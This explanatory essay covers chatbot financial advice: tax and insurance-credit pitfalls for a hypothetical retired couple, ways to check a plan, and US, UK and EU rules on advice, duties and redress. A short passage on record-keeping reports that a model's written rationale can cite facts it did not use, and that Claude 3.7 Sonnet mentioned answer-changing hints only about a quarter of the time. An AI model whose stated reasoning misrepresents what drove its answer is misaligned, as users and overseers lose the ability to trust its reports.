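A Roth conversion shows how expensive an irreversible step can be. Suppose the couple sell $102,500 of funds in 2027, and a chatbot suggests converting $40,000 of their retirement savings that year while their tax rate is low. The income tax is only $680. But the conversion raises their income from $50,625 to $90,625, which is $4,065 over the limit for an insurance credit, and they lose the credit, worth at least $24,826. Until 2017 they could have reversed the conversion, but Congress has since abolished that option. If they had made an ordinary $40,000 withdrawal instead, they could probably have put it back in time.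 A high income from a conversion can also raise Medicare premiums two years later.

Waiting can also be risky. If the couple keep checking the answer until marketplace enrolment closes, they may have to go without health cover for most of a year.

### The alternatives people have

Many people who use a chatbot wouldn't otherwise see a professional. Only 9% of British consumers take traditional financial advice, according to Mills, and £300 billion of their savings sits in low-interest accounts. In the United States, Gallup sorted people by how well their finances supported the life they wanted. Among the best-off by this measure, 60% of those who looked for guidance had used a professional adviser and 15% had used AI. Among the most stressed, 14% had used an adviser and 21% AI.

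In the NerdWallet survey, 22% of those who had asked chatbots about money said they did so because it was more affordable than a human expert, and 28% wanted an answer without being judged. Someone who is too embarrassed to show a planner their credit card debt may get help from a chatbot, even an imperfect one. In simulations, people who followed a chatbot's advice saved more and diversified better than most people do now.

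Human advisers also have faults, and Choukhmane and colleagues cite several studies that measured them. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained actors to advisers, posing as clients. The advisers often encouraged these clients to chase recent returns and favoured funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found that about 7% of American advisers had a record of misconduct. Linnainmaa and colleagues (2021) found that Canadian advisers made the same costly mistakes with their own money, so conflicts of interest don't explain all the bad advice.

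A chatbot earns no commission on the funds it mentions, but this advantage may not last. OpenAI's launch announcement for Finances describes a future in which users can get a credit card recommendation, see their odds of approval and apply inside ChatGPT. If OpenAI were paid for such applications, it would have the same kind of conflict of interest as an adviser on commission. In the British survey, 63% of consumers were highly concerned that AI would recommend products that benefit companies rather than them.

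Taha Choukhmane suggested to Morga that people use AI to explain and define things, such as the difference between a mutual fund and an index fund. This is sound but rather cautious. A chatbot can also draft a budget or a list of questions, because the user can discard a bad one. Relying on a chatbot for the couple's fund sales is riskier, and with $1,060,000 they can afford to have a professional review them.

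### Checking a plan before acting on it

Suppose a chatbot advises the couple to sell $150,000 of funds in 2027 and the other $55,000 in 2028, so that little of the money they need stays in shares. They can check this plan in an afternoon with the procedure below. No published trial seems to have tested the whole procedure, but each step addresses a failure that researchers have measured.

People deciding how far to rely on a model's financial plan can start by listing every limit the plan must meet and working out its result for each. They should do the sums themselves, because models often misstate the results of their own plans.

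| Limit | Result of the plan | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| $90,000 in cash for the deposit by the end of 2027 | $140,000 | Yes |
| $35,000 left at the end of 2028 | $35,000 | Yes |
| 2027 income between $29,863 and $86,560 | $72,000 | Yes |
| 2028 income between the same limits | $27,000 | No |

The plan looks prudent and creates no income tax, but the second year's income is $2,863 too low for the insurance credit if their state has expanded Medicaid. They can fix this by selling only $45,000 of funds in 2028 and taking $10,000 from the retirement accounts. This raises their income to $32,500, and they still owe no tax.

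This check works only for limits on the list, so the couple should first ask the chatbot which taxes, benefits and premiums depend on their income in these years, and what other details about them a plan would require. Models seldom generate questions about a user's circumstances unprompted.

Next, they change one fact and see whether the plan changes in the right direction. They should do this in a new conversation, so that the model doesn't build on its earlier answer, and also resend the original question to see how much the advice varies by chance. In Choukhmane and colleagues' tests, repeated answers to one prompt had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points in the share of stocks. The difference between two such answers has a standard deviation of 6.5 × √2, or about 9 points, so a shift of a few points can't be distinguished from chance.

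The deposit date is a good fact to change. If the couple need the $90,000 in six months instead of 18, the plan should sell shares sooner. They will also have spent $35,000 by then, and they have $60,000 in cash now, so they have to raise at least $65,000 almost immediately. If the new plan still spreads its sales over the whole year, it mentions the deadline but doesn't take it into account. If it sells sooner, the couple know that the date affects the answer, but the amounts may still be wrong.

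They then ask again with their answer about risk shifted one step, from "comfortable" to "somewhat comfortable". The $265,000 they need by the end of 2028 should stay where it was, because their attitude to risk doesn't change when the bills fall due. The other $795,000 may move, but if it moves a lot, the plan depends on an answer they might give differently next month. Suppose the recommended share of that money in stocks drops from 70% to 41%. That 29-point drop matches the average swing for older clients who changed their answer. If stocks then fell 30%, the couple would lose about $167,000 with 70% in stocks and $98,000 with 41%. Choosing between those two losses is easier than choosing between "comfortable" and "somewhat comfortable", and they can tell the chatbot which loss they could accept.

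Every threshold needs checking at its official source. For the couple, that means the IRS for the standard deduction and tax bands, and HealthCare.gov or their state's marketplace for the income limits. The figures must also be for the right year, because 2027 cover depends on the 2026 poverty line. Two of their most important figures aren't on any public list, but the fund company has a record of what they paid for their funds, and the marketplace can quote the benchmark premium for their ages and address. A second chatbot is a poor substitute for these sources, since different models can repeat the same rule of thumb, as all seven did with the 4% rule in the study Peat describes.

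Last, they ask a qualified person about the steps they can't undo. A narrow question costs less than a full financial plan and is harder to answer vaguely. They could show a tax professional the proposed sales and ask what their household income will be each year and whether they will keep the insurance credit. They should name the credit, because a professional who prepares tax returns may otherwise check only the tax. Even a $2,000 fee would be less than a tenth of the credit they could lose in 2027. They need the answer before the first sale, since the gain will count as income even if they buy the funds back the next day.

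## Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is regulated advice

In most rich countries, a planner who tells the couple which funds to sell needs authorisation from a financial regulator, but the company behind a chatbot that gives the same answer may not. Whether the company needs it depends on the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that require authorisation and those that do not. The United States, Britain and the European Union each define this boundary differently, and they wrote their main definitions before people could ask language models about investments.

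Suppose the couple describe their holdings to a general-purpose chatbot and ask which funds to sell. It tells them to sell $102,500 of their US share fund in 2027 and another $102,500 in 2028. A planner who said this for a fee would clearly be giving investment advice. The chatbot's maker, however, sells a tool with many other uses, such as writing speeches and debugging code.

### The American definition

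The federal Investment Advisers Act of 1940 applies to any person who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about securities. The person here would be the company, not the model. In 1987 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, explained how they read each part of the definition:

| Element | How the SEC's staff read it | The couple's question |
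|---|---|---|
| Advice about securities | Covers specific securities and specific categories, such as mutual funds | Met, since shares in a fund are securities |
| Compensation | Any economic benefit, including part of a general fee | Probably met by a paid subscription, less clearly by a free account |
| In the business | Giving specific advice on more than rare, isolated occasions is enough | Probably met, given how many people ask |

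On this reading, a company can be an investment adviser without calling itself one. A chatbot's maker could object that it only sells a general tool, and that a spreadsheet company does not become an adviser when a customer uses its software to pick shares. That objection is fair when the chatbot only adds up figures, but weaker for the couple's question, because spreadsheet users choose their own method, whereas the couple got the method, the fund and the amount from the chatbot.

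### Newsletters and the publisher's exclusion

The Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications with a general and regular circulation. Such a publication must offer disinterested commentary and appear on a regular schedule instead of whenever the market moves. It also can't tailor advice to a particular subscriber, as the National Law Review explains.

The Supreme Court set out the reasoning in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after his criminal convictions. He kept publishing newsletters with opinions about the market and particular shares, and the SEC sued to stop him. The Court ruled for Lowe because it read the Act as aimed at people who provide "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns", and his subscribers all received the same text. A genuine publication is presumably outside the Act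 as long as its dealings with readers stay entirely impersonal.

The chatbot's answer to the couple fits this exclusion badly because it goes to one household, appears when they ask for it, and depends on what they own. The maker might argue that the same model is available to everyone and would treat anyone with the same facts alike, so the answer is like one page of an enormous book. But the same argument would apply to robo-advisers, online services that turn a questionnaire into a portfolio by formula, and the SEC has long regulated those as investment advisers.

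An answer based on the user's own accounts is even harder to call impersonal. The Court contrasted Lowe's newsletters with the person-to-person relationships typical of advisers and clients. A chatbot is not a person, but ChatGPT's Finances feature reads a household's balances, records its plans and can use both the next time the household asks a question. In form, this is much like an adviser's relationship with a client. If the couple had asked only how fund sales affect taxes in general, the reasoning behind the exclusion would favour the chatbot's maker much more, although a reply written on demand still does not fit neatly into the category of a periodical.

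No court seems to have decided whether a general-purpose chatbot's answers are regulated advice. The chatbot's maker would also have a constitutional argument, since three of the eight justices in *Lowe* sided with Lowe on free speech grounds.

### What American regulators have said

In a speech on 3 February 2026, Brian Daly, the director of the SEC's investment management division, discussed how the agency's rules might apply to AI. According to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026), he acknowledged that it was unresolved whether AI tools could count as investment advice or marketing, whether they might require registration, and who would be responsible for what they produce. The law firm Cadwalader's *Regulatory Developments in Digital Finance, February 2026* (2026) reports that Daly also invited the industry to comment on how federal securities law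 should treat AI.

*The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) reports that in October the division's director told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI. The advice helps a registered firm that wants to use a language model, but it doesn't address whether a model's maker should register.

In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, to clarify the agency's view of brokerage and investment advice that AI agents provide. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* quotes their concern about "the accountability of AI developers". Their letter focused on trading through retail brokers, which are already regulated.

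State regulators oversee most smaller advisers. Many states follow a model law whose definition of an investment adviser expressly includes anyone who gives investment advice as an integral part of other financial services. That definition comes close to describing a budgeting assistant that also recommends funds, but no state regulator appears to have applied it to a general-purpose chatbot.

This uncertainty mostly benefits the makers, who can go on answering such questions until a regulator or a court tells them to stop.

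### An AI adviser that registered

PortfolioPilot is an AI service that reads a household's linked accounts and recommends changes to its investments. Its maker, Global Predictions, registered with the SEC as an investment adviser. If the couple linked the same accounts to PortfolioPilot and ChatGPT and asked which funds to sell, they could get the same answer from both, but only Global Predictions would be giving it as a registered investment adviser.

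Registration brings duties and supervision, but the SEC doesn't test an adviser's recommendations before registering it. Without admitting or denying SEC charges that it had misled people, Global Predictions agreed in March 2024 to pay $175,000 to settle them. It had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised tax-loss harvesting (selling investments at a loss to reduce the tax on gains), which it did not provide. So registration doesn't mean an AI adviser will get the couple's taxes right, though a regulator may check what the company promises them.

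PortfolioPilot works under the rules for human advisers, which weakens the objection to regulating chatbots that no AI service could do so. But its maker chose to build a financial service and can limit it to that, while a general-purpose chatbot has to deal with whatever people type.

### Guidance, targeted support and personal recommendations

British law distinguishes several kinds of help with investments. If the couple lived in Leeds and faced a similar choice, they might get any of these:

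| Kind of help | What they might hear | Does the firm need the FCA's permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | "Selling a fund can create a taxable gain, so some people spread sales over two tax years." | Generally not |
| Targeted support | "People who will need much of their savings within two years could consider holding less in shares." | Yes |
| Personal recommendation | "Sell half of your global share fund this year." | Yes |

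A recommendation is personal if it concerns a particular investment and the firm either presents it as suitable for the individual or bases it on their circumstances. Since April 2026, authorised firms have been able to offer targeted support, which means making suggestions to groups of customers with common characteristics. The FCA hopes this will help people who can't afford individual advice.

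A general-purpose chatbot's answer can be more personal than a bank's suggestion to thousands of similar customers because, as Mills points out, it may reflect one person's prompts, data and history. Yet the bank needs permission to make its suggestion, while an AI company may need none to tell one household which fund to sell.

In its perimeter report of March 2026, the FCA states that people who use general-purpose language models "aren't receiving regulated advice" because these tools aren't set up to help with financial advice, research or decisions. A model that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice, however, probably falls inside the regulatory perimeter.

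### The argument that the FCA is wrong

In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, the solicitor Gareth Fatchett (2026) disputes the FCA's position. Fatchett's team tested it by asking several widely available models for discrete pieces of financial advice. Fatchett accepts that there are "genuine legal complications" but thinks the conclusion that users receive no regulated advice deserves serious scrutiny.

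The wording of the law partly supports this view. British regulation applies to activities, so a firm needs permission to carry out a regulated activity whether it is a bank, a technology company or, in Mills's example, a dentist. One such activity is advising someone on the merits of buying, selling or keeping a particular investment. Since 2018 an authorised firm has generally needed permission to advise only if it makes personal recommendations. Firms without authorisation are still subject to the older, wider definition, which covers advice on a particular investment even if the advice isn't personal. An AI company without authorisation therefore faces a stricter test than a bank does.

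"Sell half of your global share fund" seems to meet that test. The FCA's explanation is about the tool's purpose, but the definition is about what the firm tells the investor.

Purpose can still matter, because a firm needs permission only if it advises by way of business, and the maker could argue that its business is general software. The law also exempts advice in publications and regularly updated information services whose main purpose isn't to give investment advice or lead people to trade. A company based abroad can sometimes rely on a further exclusion when a British customer approaches it first. Together these defences may well justify the FCA's conclusion, but they depend on the product. If OpenAI brought Finances to Britain, it would find it hard to argue that the feature wasn't set up to help with financial decisions, since finance professionals helped the company test how well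 it did so.

### The Mills Review and the FCA's response

The Mills Review, which the FCA published on 6 July 2026, concluded that the activity-based system was broadly sound but under pressure, mainly from general-purpose AI, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). Its first recommendation was for the FCA to consider reviewing the perimeter within three to six months, or by early January 2027 at the latest.

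Mills wanted lawyers to examine how the business test applies to general-purpose tools and where guidance becomes advice in a conversation. They would also examine the rules on promoting investments and arranging deals, which will matter more if assistants start to place trades. The FCA could then rewrite its guidance, ask the government to change the regulatory perimeter, or leave both as they are. The need for this work suggests that the law is less clear than the FCA's statement implies.

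The review also suggested ways to intervene without making AI companies become authorised advisers. The Designated Activities Regime lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under the FCA's rules without requiring full authorisation. Mills recommended that, in the longer term, the FCA consider seeking direct powers under this regime and under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which currently gives such powers to Britain's competition authority.

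The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, responded on 19 October in the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work, but doesn't specify whether the perimeter review was one of them. Grice reports that Rusu asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". She set no deadline. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026), Rusu said the answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear.

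Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, ruled out campaigning for new legislation on AI, as Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports. The decision is hard to reconcile with the advice to consider asking for more powers. The FCA can still change its own guidance, which Mills thought could provide early clarity.

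Disclaimers could correct one mistake that many users make. In the FCA's July survey of younger investors, 32% wrongly believed they could get compensation if AI advice went wrong. Telling them plainly that they can't might persuade some of them to check a plan before acting on it. A disclaimer would do much less about bad advice itself, since a couple who read "this is not regulated advice" above a plan still can't see that the plan forfeits a benefit. And if the answer meets the legal definition of advice, calling it something else won't exempt it from regulation.

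### The European test

In the European Union, the securities directive known as MiFID II defines investment advice as a personal recommendation to a client about one or more transactions in financial instruments. The detailed rules are close to the British ones for authorised firms, which descend from them. For the couple's answer, they require the following:

| Condition | Does the answer meet it? |
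|---|---|
| The recipient is an investor or potential investor | Yes |
| The firm presents it as suitable for them or considers their circumstances | Yes, if it uses their holdings and deadlines |
| It recommends a step such as buying, selling or holding a particular instrument | Yes, because it names a fund |
| It does not go exclusively to the public | Yes, because only the couple receive it |

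Small changes to the answer would change whether it counts as regulated advice. "Sell some of your shares before touching your pension" names no particular instrument, so it is probably only general advice. A list of popular funds on a public web page would fail the last condition.

Even when an answer counts as investment advice, the chatbot's maker may not need authorisation. MiFID II exempts people who give investment advice in the course of another professional activity, if nobody pays specifically for the advice. The exemption suits an accountant who mentions a fund to a client. An AI company could try to claim it too, because subscribers pay the same monthly price whether or not they ask about investments. The exemption would be harder to claim for a company that charges extra for a finance feature.

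The EU's AI Act doesn't fill the gap. It imposes its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not investment advice. A system that scores the couple's mortgage application is therefore high-risk, while one that tells them to sell every fund they own generally isn't, even though the sale could cost them more. The difference makes some sense, because a bank can use a credit score to refuse them a loan, whereas they can ignore a chatbot. The Act does require companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but ChatGPT users presumably know that already.

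### When half the answer is about tax

All these definitions concern investments, but the couple's choice of funds depends mainly on tax and their health insurance credit. Tax advice comes under different rules, and in the United States they are looser. Treasury rules cover the lawyers, accountants and others who represent taxpayers before the IRS, and anyone who prepares returns for pay must have an identification number. In 2014, a federal appeals court ruled that the IRS couldn't use its power over those representatives to license everyone who prepares returns. People who only answer tax questions generally need no federal licence.

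One reply to the couple can therefore fall under two sets of rules:

| Part of the reply | Which American rules apply |
|---|---|
| "Gains on funds you have held for over a year may be taxed at 0%." | General tax information, so no licence |
| "This sale keeps your income below $86,560, so you keep your insurance credit." | Tax and benefits advice, usually with no federal licence |
| "Sell $102,500 of your US share fund." | The Investment Advisers Act, if the maker counts as an adviser |

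A mistake in the middle sentence would cost the couple the most. A company worried about securities law could train its model to omit the last sentence and keep the other two. The couple would very likely still sell the fund, and they would be no better protected against the mistake about their income.

The rules on tax advice differ between countries. In Britain, the FCA doesn't regulate tax advice as such. A 2026 requirement to register with the tax authority covers advisers who deal with the authority on clients' behalf, which a chatbot doesn't do. Germany generally reserves commercial help with tax matters for licensed professionals. The same reply could therefore be unregulated as tax advice in Britain but raise a licensing question in Germany.

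Moving the perimeter to bring chatbots under investment rules would make the maker answerable for recommending a sale and, under the suitability rule, probably for overlooking the sale's tax effects. It would not cover a stand-alone answer about the income ceiling, yet many of the costliest errors in tests of chatbots, such as the one about British pensions, concern tax and benefit rules.

### Whether to move the boundary

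People who want to extend the perimeter argue that a chatbot doing the same job as a regulated adviser can do the same harm. The couple lose the same credit whether a planner, PortfolioPilot or a general-purpose chatbot overlooks it, and it is hard to justify protecting them only in the first two cases. The British trade body TISA warns of people acting on unsuitable recommendations "with no clear accountability, suitability assessment or route to redress", according to mallowstreet's *FCA urged to act on unregulated AI tools*. TISA has an interest in the outcome because it represents savings and investment firms that compete with chatbots, but that doesn't make the comparison wrong.

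Waiting to regulate also carries risk. Mills expects AI companies to experiment with referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing, and warns that activity much like regulated advice may become established outside the perimeter before oversight adapts. Rules are easier to introduce before an industry depends on the income they would restrict. The law firm TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* adds that the present boundary creates tension between regulated firms and their unregulated competitors. A bank that has to test its assistant for suitability may well launch a more cautious product than a company that doesn't, and lose customers to that company.

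Regulating chatbots' answers as advice could hurt the many people who don't pay for traditional advice and might otherwise get no help. If authorisation were expensive, makers might charge for financial questions or train their models to refuse them, and the users with the least money would have the fewest alternatives. In the FCA's savings experiment, a chatbot that couldn't give advice did worse than written guidance. This is only weak evidence about the effect of cautious answers, because the experiment didn't include a chatbot that could give advice.

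It is also hard to tell when a conversation becomes regulated advice. A user might start by asking what a capital gain is and, ten messages later, ask which fund to sell. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* reports Mills's view that continuous, adaptive recommendations may start to look like regulated advice, but there may be no single message where the change happens. Users can disguise a personal question by asking about "an imaginary couple aged 62". Anyone with a good enough computer can also run a downloaded model at home, and then there may be no company providing the advice that a regulator could authorise.

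The weight these arguments deserve depends on what people would do without the chatbot. Someone who uses a chatbot instead of paying a planner loses protection, but even mediocre advice may help someone who would otherwise have left £50,000 in an account paying no interest. Surveys show that both kinds of people use chatbots. Nobody has measured how much each group gains or loses, so confidence on either side seems premature.

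A narrower rule might avoid some of the trade-off. Regulators could leave explanations alone and regulate features that use a household's account data to recommend particular investments, or that earn the company money when the user follows the recommendation. In both cases the company has deliberately chosen to offer something close to advice, and it can afford to check a list of income limits before its model recommends a sale. Britain's designated activities rules seem a possible template, since they can attach conditions to one activity without requiring the whole company to become an authorised adviser.

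The couple could still paste a fund statement into an ordinary chat window and get an unregulated answer from the same model. If most people ask about their money that way, a rule about linked accounts would protect relatively few of them. It might also discourage companies from building the linked version, which is safer and has more information to work with.

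## Duties of firms and redress for users

Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union all hold that a planner who drafts a client's plan with a language model owes the client the same duties as one who works it out by hand. They differ more on what happens after a mistake. A household's chance of getting its money back then depends largely on who supplied the answer.

### Suitability, factor by factor

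American brokerage firms answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the SEC supervises. Under FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, a broker must use reasonable diligence to learn about a customer and have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits them. The rule lists nine factors, and almost all of them affect the hypothetical couple's plan:

| Factor | The couple's case | What it should affect |
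|---|---|---|
| Age | Both 62 | Withdrawal penalties and the years until Medicare |
| Other investments | $700,000 in retirement accounts | Which account to draw on |
| Financial situation and needs | No salary, $70,000 a year of spending | How much to raise |
| Tax status | Joint return, $135,000 gain in the funds | The income each sale creates |
| Investment objectives | A house, then a long retirement | Which money to invest for growth |
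| Investment experience | Unknown | Which products they can judge |
| Time horizon | 18 months for the deposit, decades for the rest | How much to keep out of shares |
| Liquidity needs | $90,000, plus $35,000 in reserve | When to sell |
| Risk tolerance | "Comfortable with risk" | Only the money they won't need soon |

Health insurance isn't on the list, but it arguably belongs under tax status, since the insurance credit is legally a tax credit. Asking two retired 62-year-olds how they are insured also seems well within reasonable diligence. A broker might reply that the couple never mentioned their marketplace plan, and that the rule covers "any other information the customer may disclose", which seems to make disclosure the customer's responsibility.

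The rule also covers advice to hold an investment, as FINRA explains in its guidance. Telling a user "Leave the deposit money in your funds until you need it" therefore counts as a recommendation, just as "sell" does.

### What American firms owe a household

For most households, the SEC's stricter Regulation Best Interest has replaced this rule. It covers brokers' recommendations to retail customers, and FINRA notes that Rule 2111 does not apply to those recommendations. The regulation's care obligation uses the same nine factors, but the broker must reasonably believe that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest, after considering costs and reasonably available alternatives. Selling $205,000 of funds at once might pass as suitable for the couple, but it is harder to defend as in their best interest when two sales of $102,500 would have kept their insurance credit.

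Registered investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty, which includes a duty of care. According to a lawyer's article for Law360 (2026), this duty requires a firm that uses AI to be able to explain in plain English what the model does and why it is fit for the task, and to have a reasonable basis for relying on the output. The firm should also keep monitoring the model, and if it finds that the model does not account for income ceilings, it should identify the other clients affected and correct their plans.

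SEC examiners will ask whether a product's liquidity, volatility, time horizon and costs fit the client, according to *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). They could catch a plan that keeps the couple's deposit in shares. But they could easily miss the lost credit, because the fund suits the couple well enough and the mistake is in the timing of the sale.

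The SEC's 2027 exam priorities include AI under the name "super intelligence", a term that a September executive order told agencies to use. According to a law firm cited by Hunter in *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026), the emphasis has moved from what firms claim about their AI to how they defend themselves against AI-enabled attacks. In 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal that would have required firms to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest arising from AI (Cohen Milstein, *Two Administrations, Two Divergent Approaches in Regulating Investment Advisors’ AI Use*, 2025).

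Experience with robo-advisers suggests that the existing duties are easy to breach. The SEC examined a group of them and sent nearly all a deficiency letter, according to Seward & Kissel (2021). BCLP's *The SEC Declares You All Fail* lists the failings, which included collecting too little information from clients, not testing whether the advice suited them and not acting on changes in their finances. Those services ran on fixed formulas, which are much easier to test than a language model.

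### The 2024 cases over false claims

In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases over false claims about AI, a practice known as AI washing. The cases were against Global Predictions, the maker of PortfolioPilot, and Delphia, an adviser that paid $225,000. Delphia had advertised that its algorithm chose investments using data its clients shared, such as bank and social media records, but according to the SEC, it did not use that data.

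Both cases were about marketing, so the SEC did not have to decide whether an AI's recommendation suited the person who received it. No enforcement case seems to have decided that since.

The Delphia case may still be relevant to ordinary advice. Suppose a firm uses a model to advise the couple and tells them, "Because you need $90,000 in 18 months, we recommend this portfolio," when the model would have recommended the same portfolio without the deadline. Like Delphia, the firm has told clients that it used their information when that information had no effect. Rich Chen, a lawyer who works with advisers, points out that a negligent misstatement can breach the Advisers Act without any intent to deceive, though nobody has tested this on AI output. A regulator would have to show that the sentence was false, which is difficult with the records most firms keep.

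The number of SEC enforcement actions also continued to fall, to 348 in the year to September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). However, the agency's leaders reject such counts as a measure of success.

### British and European duties

British advisers must meet suitability rules similar to the American ones. The Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, goes further and requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including by avoiding foreseeable harm. If a bank knows that its assistant overlooks benefit limits, it would struggle to argue that a customer's loss of benefits was unforeseeable. Mills finds that the duty is straightforward to apply when AI supports a person's decision. It is harder to apply when a system makes thousands of small decisions, because the customer may lose money before noticing anything.

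The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm's business. If a firm's AI assistant gives advice that breaks the rules, the FCA can penalise the responsible executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. No firm that responded to the Mills Review wanted this changed, but many were still working out how to comply as they automated more.

In the European Union, MiFID II requires an adviser to learn about a client's knowledge and experience, objectives, risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. The American list doesn't name this last item, risk capacity, and leaves it to be inferred from the client's financial situation. A firm that can't get the information must not make a recommendation, and using an automated system does not reduce its responsibility. A general-purpose chatbot under the same rule would have to ask about the couple's finances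 or decline to recommend a sale.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) applied these duties to AI in a May 2024 statement. The statement covers staff who consult a tool such as ChatGPT on their own initiative, with or without their managers' approval. ESMA also expects firms to test their systems and keep records of how they use AI and of any complaints about it.

European firms must also give retail clients a written explanation of how the advice suits them, normally before the trade. A language model can write a persuasive explanation for almost any portfolio in seconds.

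### What would prove that the model used a fact

A firm may have to show an examiner that its model took account of the couple's need for cash. American brokers must seek and consider such facts, but FINRA has explained that Rule 2111 contains almost no explicit requirement to document this. Newer guidance on AI, in FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), suggests much fuller records. It mentions storing prompts and outputs, tracking which version of a model the firm used and when, and having people review the results.

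FINRA's next oversight report came out on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that a quarter of member firms now tell FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. For agents that complete tasks with little human involvement, FINRA suggests keeping detailed activity logs and blocking access to trading or payment systems. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* states that its observations on agents create no new requirements, but Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* concludes that keeping only the final output is not enough.

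A complete log can prove that the $90,000 deadline was in the prompt, but not that the deadline affected the recommendation. The model's written rationale doesn't prove this either, since a model can mention a fact it did not use. Even intermediate reasoning is unreliable evidence. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints that changed its answers, and the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

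Better evidence would come from running the same prompt on the same model with only the deadline changed. One rerun isn't enough, because chance alone moves the advice. If single answers have a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points in the share of stocks, as GPT-5.2's did, and the firm runs each version n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

6.5 × √(2/n)

With ten runs of each version, that is 2.9 points, so a shift of more than about 6 points is unlikely to be chance. The firm should save these runs along with the prompt, any retrieved documents, the model version and any changes a human reviewer made. It should run the test when it gives the advice, because the developer may have withdrawn that model version by the time anyone complains.

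A firm can rerun a model on the couple's case without the deadline for a few dollars. The same test can't be required of human planners, whose notes may also be rationalisations after the fact, because they can't be made to forget the deadline. As the test becomes routine, a firm that skips it may find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

### One wrong answer and the size of the loss

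Suppose the couple sell $205,000 of their funds in 2027 because they read in a language model's answer that they would owe no federal income tax. That is correct, but the sale puts their income over the ceiling for the insurance credit. When they file their return in spring 2028, they learn that they must repay the credit.

If they had split the sale evenly, their 2027 credit would have been at least $24,826, so the mistake cost them roughly that much. They can still get the 2028 credit by withdrawing about $30,000 from their retirement accounts that year, and they would owe no tax on the withdrawal. A court would probably expect them to do this, because people generally can't recover losses they could reasonably have avoided.

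The other side might dispute even the first year's loss, because selling everything at once took the second $102,500 out of shares a year early. If shares fell 30% that year, the bad advice spared the couple a $30,750 loss, which is more than the credit.

### If a registered adviser or a bank gave the answer

A registered adviser who uses a language model is still responsible for the advice, because the adviser owes the duty to the client. In *Transamerica v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can use the Investment Advisers Act to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover their fees, but not to claim damages. To seek damages, they would have to bring a state-law claim for negligence or breach of fiduciary duty, and many advisory contracts send such claims to private arbitration.

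The adviser's best defence may be a clause stating that the firm does not give tax advice. Such clauses are common and sometimes reasonable, but the defence is weak here because the adviser recommended this sale for its tax treatment.

If the answer came from the brokerage arm of their bank, the couple could require the firm to arbitrate through FINRA. A claim of this size normally goes to one arbitrator, who decides it on the documents unless the customer asks for a hearing. Arbitrators usually don't explain their awards, so other firms and customers might learn very little even from a string of cases about AI advice.

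A Canadian case suggests that the bank couldn't always avoid liability by arguing that its assistant only provides general information. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. This was a small-claims decision that binds no other court. The case also differs from the couple's because the chatbot misstated the airline's own policy, and the correct version was on its website, whereas the bank didn't write the rules on insurance credits.

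A couple in Britain with a comparable loss would have an easier route. They could complain to the firm and then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and can order a firm to pay more than £400,000. If an authorised adviser has gone out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme can pay up to £85,000 for bad investment advice. SIPC, the American scheme for failed brokerages, replaces missing cash and securities but doesn't cover losses from bad advice.

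| Source of the answer | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised or registered adviser | State-law claim, often in private arbitration | Ombudsman, or the compensation scheme if the firm has failed |
| Bank's assistant | FINRA arbitration if the brokerage arm made the recommendation | Ombudsman, if the answer was part of a service it covers |
| General-purpose chatbot | Claim against the maker, subject to its terms | Court claim, with no ombudsman or compensation scheme |

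### If a general-purpose chatbot gave the answer

The couple's first obstacle would be the terms of use. In 2025, OpenAI's US terms told users not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice and sent most disputes to arbitration. They also capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the past 12 months. On a $20 monthly plan, the cap would be $240, about 1% of the couple's loss.

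British and European law makes such caps harder to enforce against consumers. In Britain, a trader must provide a paid service with reasonable care and skill and can't contract out of that duty. Unfair terms don't bind the consumer. The couple would still have to prove that the maker was careless, and a wrong answer alone may not prove this, since every current model sometimes makes mistakes.

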